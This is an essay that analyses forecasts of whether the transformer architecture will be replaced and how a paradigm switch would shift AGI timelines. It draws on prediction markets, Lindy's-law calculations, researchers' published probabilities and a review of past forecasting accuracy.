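Mixture-of-experts models are easier to classify than diffusion models. A trader on Manifold asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count as transformers as long as their experts are transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion, Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle. Another market on Manifold treats diffusion language models as a new kind of model but mixture-of-experts models as the old kind. The same diffusion model could therefore count as a transformer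 in one forecast and as a replacement for transformers in another.

This hasn't mattered much in practice. In May 2026, traders on Polymarket, another prediction market, gave a diffusion language model about a 5% chance of topping a chatbot leaderboard before 2027, according to Orrery's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?*

Mixed designs such as MiniMax-01 are more likely to cause a dispute. A developer could replace attention layers one at a time until only a few were left, with no obvious point where the model stopped being a transformer. Even the last row of the table is debatable, since state-space layers can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) ask in a survey of alternatives whether "pure-attention transformers" may soon lose their dominance. They could lose it to models that still use some attention, in which case Frankle could still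 win.

Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* had a more useful rule. A new architecture counted only if it differed from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and close calls were decided in the transformer's favor. In December 2025, weeks before the market closed, traders gave transformers a 97% chance of still leading. Someone still has to judge how different two architectures are, and state-space models are hard to classify because they partly return to recurrent networks.

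Forecasters could avoid the argument by predicting how many of a model's layers use full attention. For example, someone might give a 60% chance that the top open-weight model in 2029 uses full attention in most of its layers, a 35% chance that it uses it in a few, and a 5% chance that it uses it in none. These numbers are only an illustration, but the question is clear enough to bet on.

Questions with longer horizons have the same difficulties. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defines a transformer-like design in detail, based on multi-head self-attention. The chance of such a design stood at 63%, but only about ten people had traded in the market. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15% in April 2026, which implies an 85% chance that transformers stay dominant across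 language, images and other fields. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain the 22-point gap.

### Estimating from the transformer's age

Alexander takes a simpler approach and bases his forecast on how long the transformer has already lasted. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more.

Suppose a paradigm will last T years in total, and we look at it at a random moment, when it is a years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts at least t more years if T is greater than a + t, which is the same as saying that a/T is less than a/(a + t). The chance of that is

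P(lasts t more years) = a / (a + t)

Setting this to one half gives t = a, so the median wait for a replacement equals the paradigm's age. Setting it to three quarters gives t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance of a replacement within a third of that age. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so its median wait is nine years and its 25th percentile is three. For modern deep learning, which *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and a little over five. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a change as large as the transformer or deep learning should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

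The answer depends heavily on which paradigm the forecaster picks. This table uses the dates in Alexander's own list of landmarks.

| Paradigm | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of replacement within | Median wait | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 5% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
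| RLHF and chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years | 43% |
| Long reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four paradigm changes in the eight years since 2018, including the moves to few-shot prompting and to reasoning models. All of them kept the transformer. At that rate, another change would come within about two years, but it might be no larger than the last one.

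The rule makes RL more likely than the transformer to be replaced. That ranking is reasonable, because developers can change the training method and keep their existing base model. The 60% figure is much less convincing, because it is based only on how new reasoning models are. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the same formula gave it a 1 in 9 chance of lasting until 2026. One surprising survival doesn't refute the formula, but it shows that the formula is a poor guide to how long a young technology will last.

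The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful when research is growing quickly. Suppose the arrival of new paradigms depends on total research effort rather than time, and effort has doubled every two years since 2017. Much of that effort is recent, so the field would add another third of its total since 2017 in less than ten months and double the total in about two years. The 25th percentile would fall from three years to ten months, and the median from nine years to two.

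That calculation assumes that new paradigms don't get harder to find. Alexander thinks they do, but that growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out, so the time between advances stays about constant. He expects the unusually fast growth of AI research to bring the next paradigm sooner and therefore treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

The formula estimates when someone will develop a new architecture, so its result isn't an upper bound on when that architecture will dominate. Past changes took between one and 4.5 years to get from an early paper to a leading model. Adding this delay would put the 25th percentile for dominance four to 7.5 years away. But the next important paper may already exist. If Titans or test-time training turns out to be the replacement, only the delay remains.

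The formula does reasonably well on the wager. In October 2022, it gave transformers a 56% chance of staying dominant until January 2027. By April 2026, that had risen to about 92%, far above Manifold's 64%. Even 92% was probably too low, since a rival architecture would have needed to win most language benchmarks within nine months.

### Published probabilities

When researchers give probabilities, they are usually forecasting something other than whether the transformer will be replaced. In June 2025, for example, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research commented on an essay in which Byrnes argued that language models won't scale to superintelligence. Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is a 65% chance that developers will have built it basically by scaling language models.

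Greenblatt's event is broad: it includes RL on agent tasks that starts from a language model, and probably also a new attention mechanism or a much better RL algorithm. AGI here means roughly AI that can fully automate AI research. Greenblatt described the view as not very well considered, but found it hard to imagine assigning a probability above 90% or below 30%. Greenblatt's probability for superintelligence was much lower, perhaps 30%.

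Another commenter suggested replacing 2035 with 2030 or 2032, because growth in computing power would have to slow around then and fresh text for pretraining would be running short. If language models hadn't automated AI research by then, the commenter would take it as strong evidence that a new paradigm was needed. The choice of year matters because an early AGI is more likely to come from methods that already work.

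Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, suggested in 2025 that there was roughly an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. Kokotajlo's examples were online learning and "neuralese", in which a model reasons with internal vectors instead of readable text. An 8% annual chance adds up to

1 − 0.92^3 ≈ 22%

over three years, and 34% over five. Alexander's formula gives 25% and 36%. The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Kokotajlo's breakthrough has to produce superhuman coders quickly, which many new architectures wouldn't do, but a transformer that reasoned in neuralese would qualify.

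Greenblatt also distinguished a new paradigm from a sudden jump in progress. He estimated about a 10% chance that a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress would happen before AI could fully automate AI research. New methods usually work badly at first, so labs could switch to one without a sharp change in the pace of progress.

### Whether continual learning would bring AGI sooner

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the growth of AI computing, argued around the end of 2025 that continual learning might not bring AGI sooner. In Nesov's view, pretraining gives models broad but shallow abilities, while RLVR can make them superhuman, but only at the narrow skills that people have built tasks for. AGI would need both the breadth of pretraining and the depth of RL. A model that remembered last week's work would be more useful, but its abilities wouldn't necessarily be deeper or broader.

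Nesov allowed an exception for a model that could respond to an unfamiliar job by building its own tasks and checks and then running RL on them, because it would automate the work that keeps RL narrow. The argument also covers only 2026 to 2028. Nesov thought continual learning could get many more companies to use AI and so help pay for data centres of 5 gigawatts or more by 2028 to 2030.

Those data centres might allow more general forms of RL. Developers could have a model reason before it predicts the next word of ordinary text, and reward it for predicting well. This would need no specially built tasks, but it would use far more computing power per word than pretraining does. Another commenter objected that spending that computing power on a larger model would improve predictions more. Nesov replied that the method might still be worthwhile once text became scarcer than computing power.

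When Nesov made the same point in a discussion, a reader replied that continual learning should greatly increase the length of tasks a model can do. This is a fair objection if Patel is right that most jobs depend on knowledge that workers pick up on the job. Nesov is more persuasive about AI research, where results are easier to check and much of the knowledge it requires is already published. When a product updates its weights, a forecaster should therefore first ask what it learns, because a model that picks up a client's preferences should change forecasts of AGI much less than one that teaches itself new skills.

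### How much a switch would change the date

A simple mixture shows how much forecasts of advanced AI depend on whether it needs a new paradigm. Let q be the probability that it does, and t the number of years after the end of 2026. Advanced AI here means AI that can automate AI research. Then

P(arrival within t years) = (1 − q) · A(t) + q · B(t)

A(t) is the chance of arrival within t years if current methods are enough, and B(t) is the chance if they aren't. For illustration, suppose current methods would have a 20% chance of success each year, so A(t) = 1 − 0.8^t. If they aren't enough, someone first has to develop a new paradigm, and developers then need two years to scale it up. Alexander's formula gives the timing of the new paradigm, so B(t) = (t − 2) / (t + 7) for t ≥ 2.

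| Chance that a switch is needed | Arrival by the end of 2030 | Arrival before 2035 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 79% | 2030 |
| 50% | 39% | 62% | 2032 |
| 90% | 22% | 44% | 2036 |

Under these assumptions, even someone nearly certain that a switch is necessary should put the chance of arrival by 2030 above one in five. But q matters, since changing it moves the median by about six years.

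The value of q matters much less if the switch is quick. Suppose the median wait for a new paradigm is two years, as in the research-effort calculation, and scaling up takes one year. With Alexander's formula and a two-year-old paradigm, B(t) becomes (t − 1) / (t + 1). The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then 60% with a switch and 59% without one.

People who agree that language models aren't enough can therefore still disagree by a decade about when advanced AI will arrive. When Patel asked why AI abilities might not explode by 2036, O'Neill said, as 张 reports it, that further progress might require a fundamentally new technology that existing models can't invent. Research would then stall when researchers most needed help. Epoch AI's test, in which two models failed to match SDPO, makes this more plausible, though it covered only one invention.

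Greenblatt's 65% can't go directly into the mixture because it applies only to cases where AGI arrives before 2035, and those are mostly cases where current methods work. With the slower version of B, a 53% chance that a switch is needed implies the same 65% chance that an AGI built before 2035 came from current methods. Someone could therefore accept Greenblatt's figure and still think it more likely than not that a switch is needed.

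### How earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasts of AI capabilities have underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd found that their predictions did well if "six months" was read as six to 18 months.

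Todd's forecasts from August 2025 predicted faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year earlier. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI did so in September 2026.

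Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd set many forecasts between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read benchmark scores too literally. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts were too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Todd puts it at 70% to 90% and counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Todd's own median forecast for revenue from leading AI models, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may also prove too high.

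Capabilities have beaten most expectations without a replacement for the transformer, so this record doesn't show that forecasts of a new architecture are also too slow. In March 2025, Todd argued that pretraining, RL, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Rush bet on a new architecture and will probably lose. A forecaster who learned from both cases would expect faster progress from existing designs, which would make replacing them less urgent.

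Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research should suit models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand a result, while labs mostly just want a method that works.

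Patel's new forecast could hold even if another architecture replaces the transformer. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measures of progress that would apply to any architecture, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Automated researchers could use such measures to compare the transformer with possible replacements. Patel discusses an objection from Cindy Wu that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. He answers that general improvements in learning tend to show up on many measures at once, as when the transformer, invented for translation, turned out to be good at much else. That would help automated researchers recognise a large improvement, but they would still need a way to find it among thousands of misleading small ones.

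Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 27 debate with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more capable than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil still expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed, so another year of fast progress would also fit Erdil's forecast.
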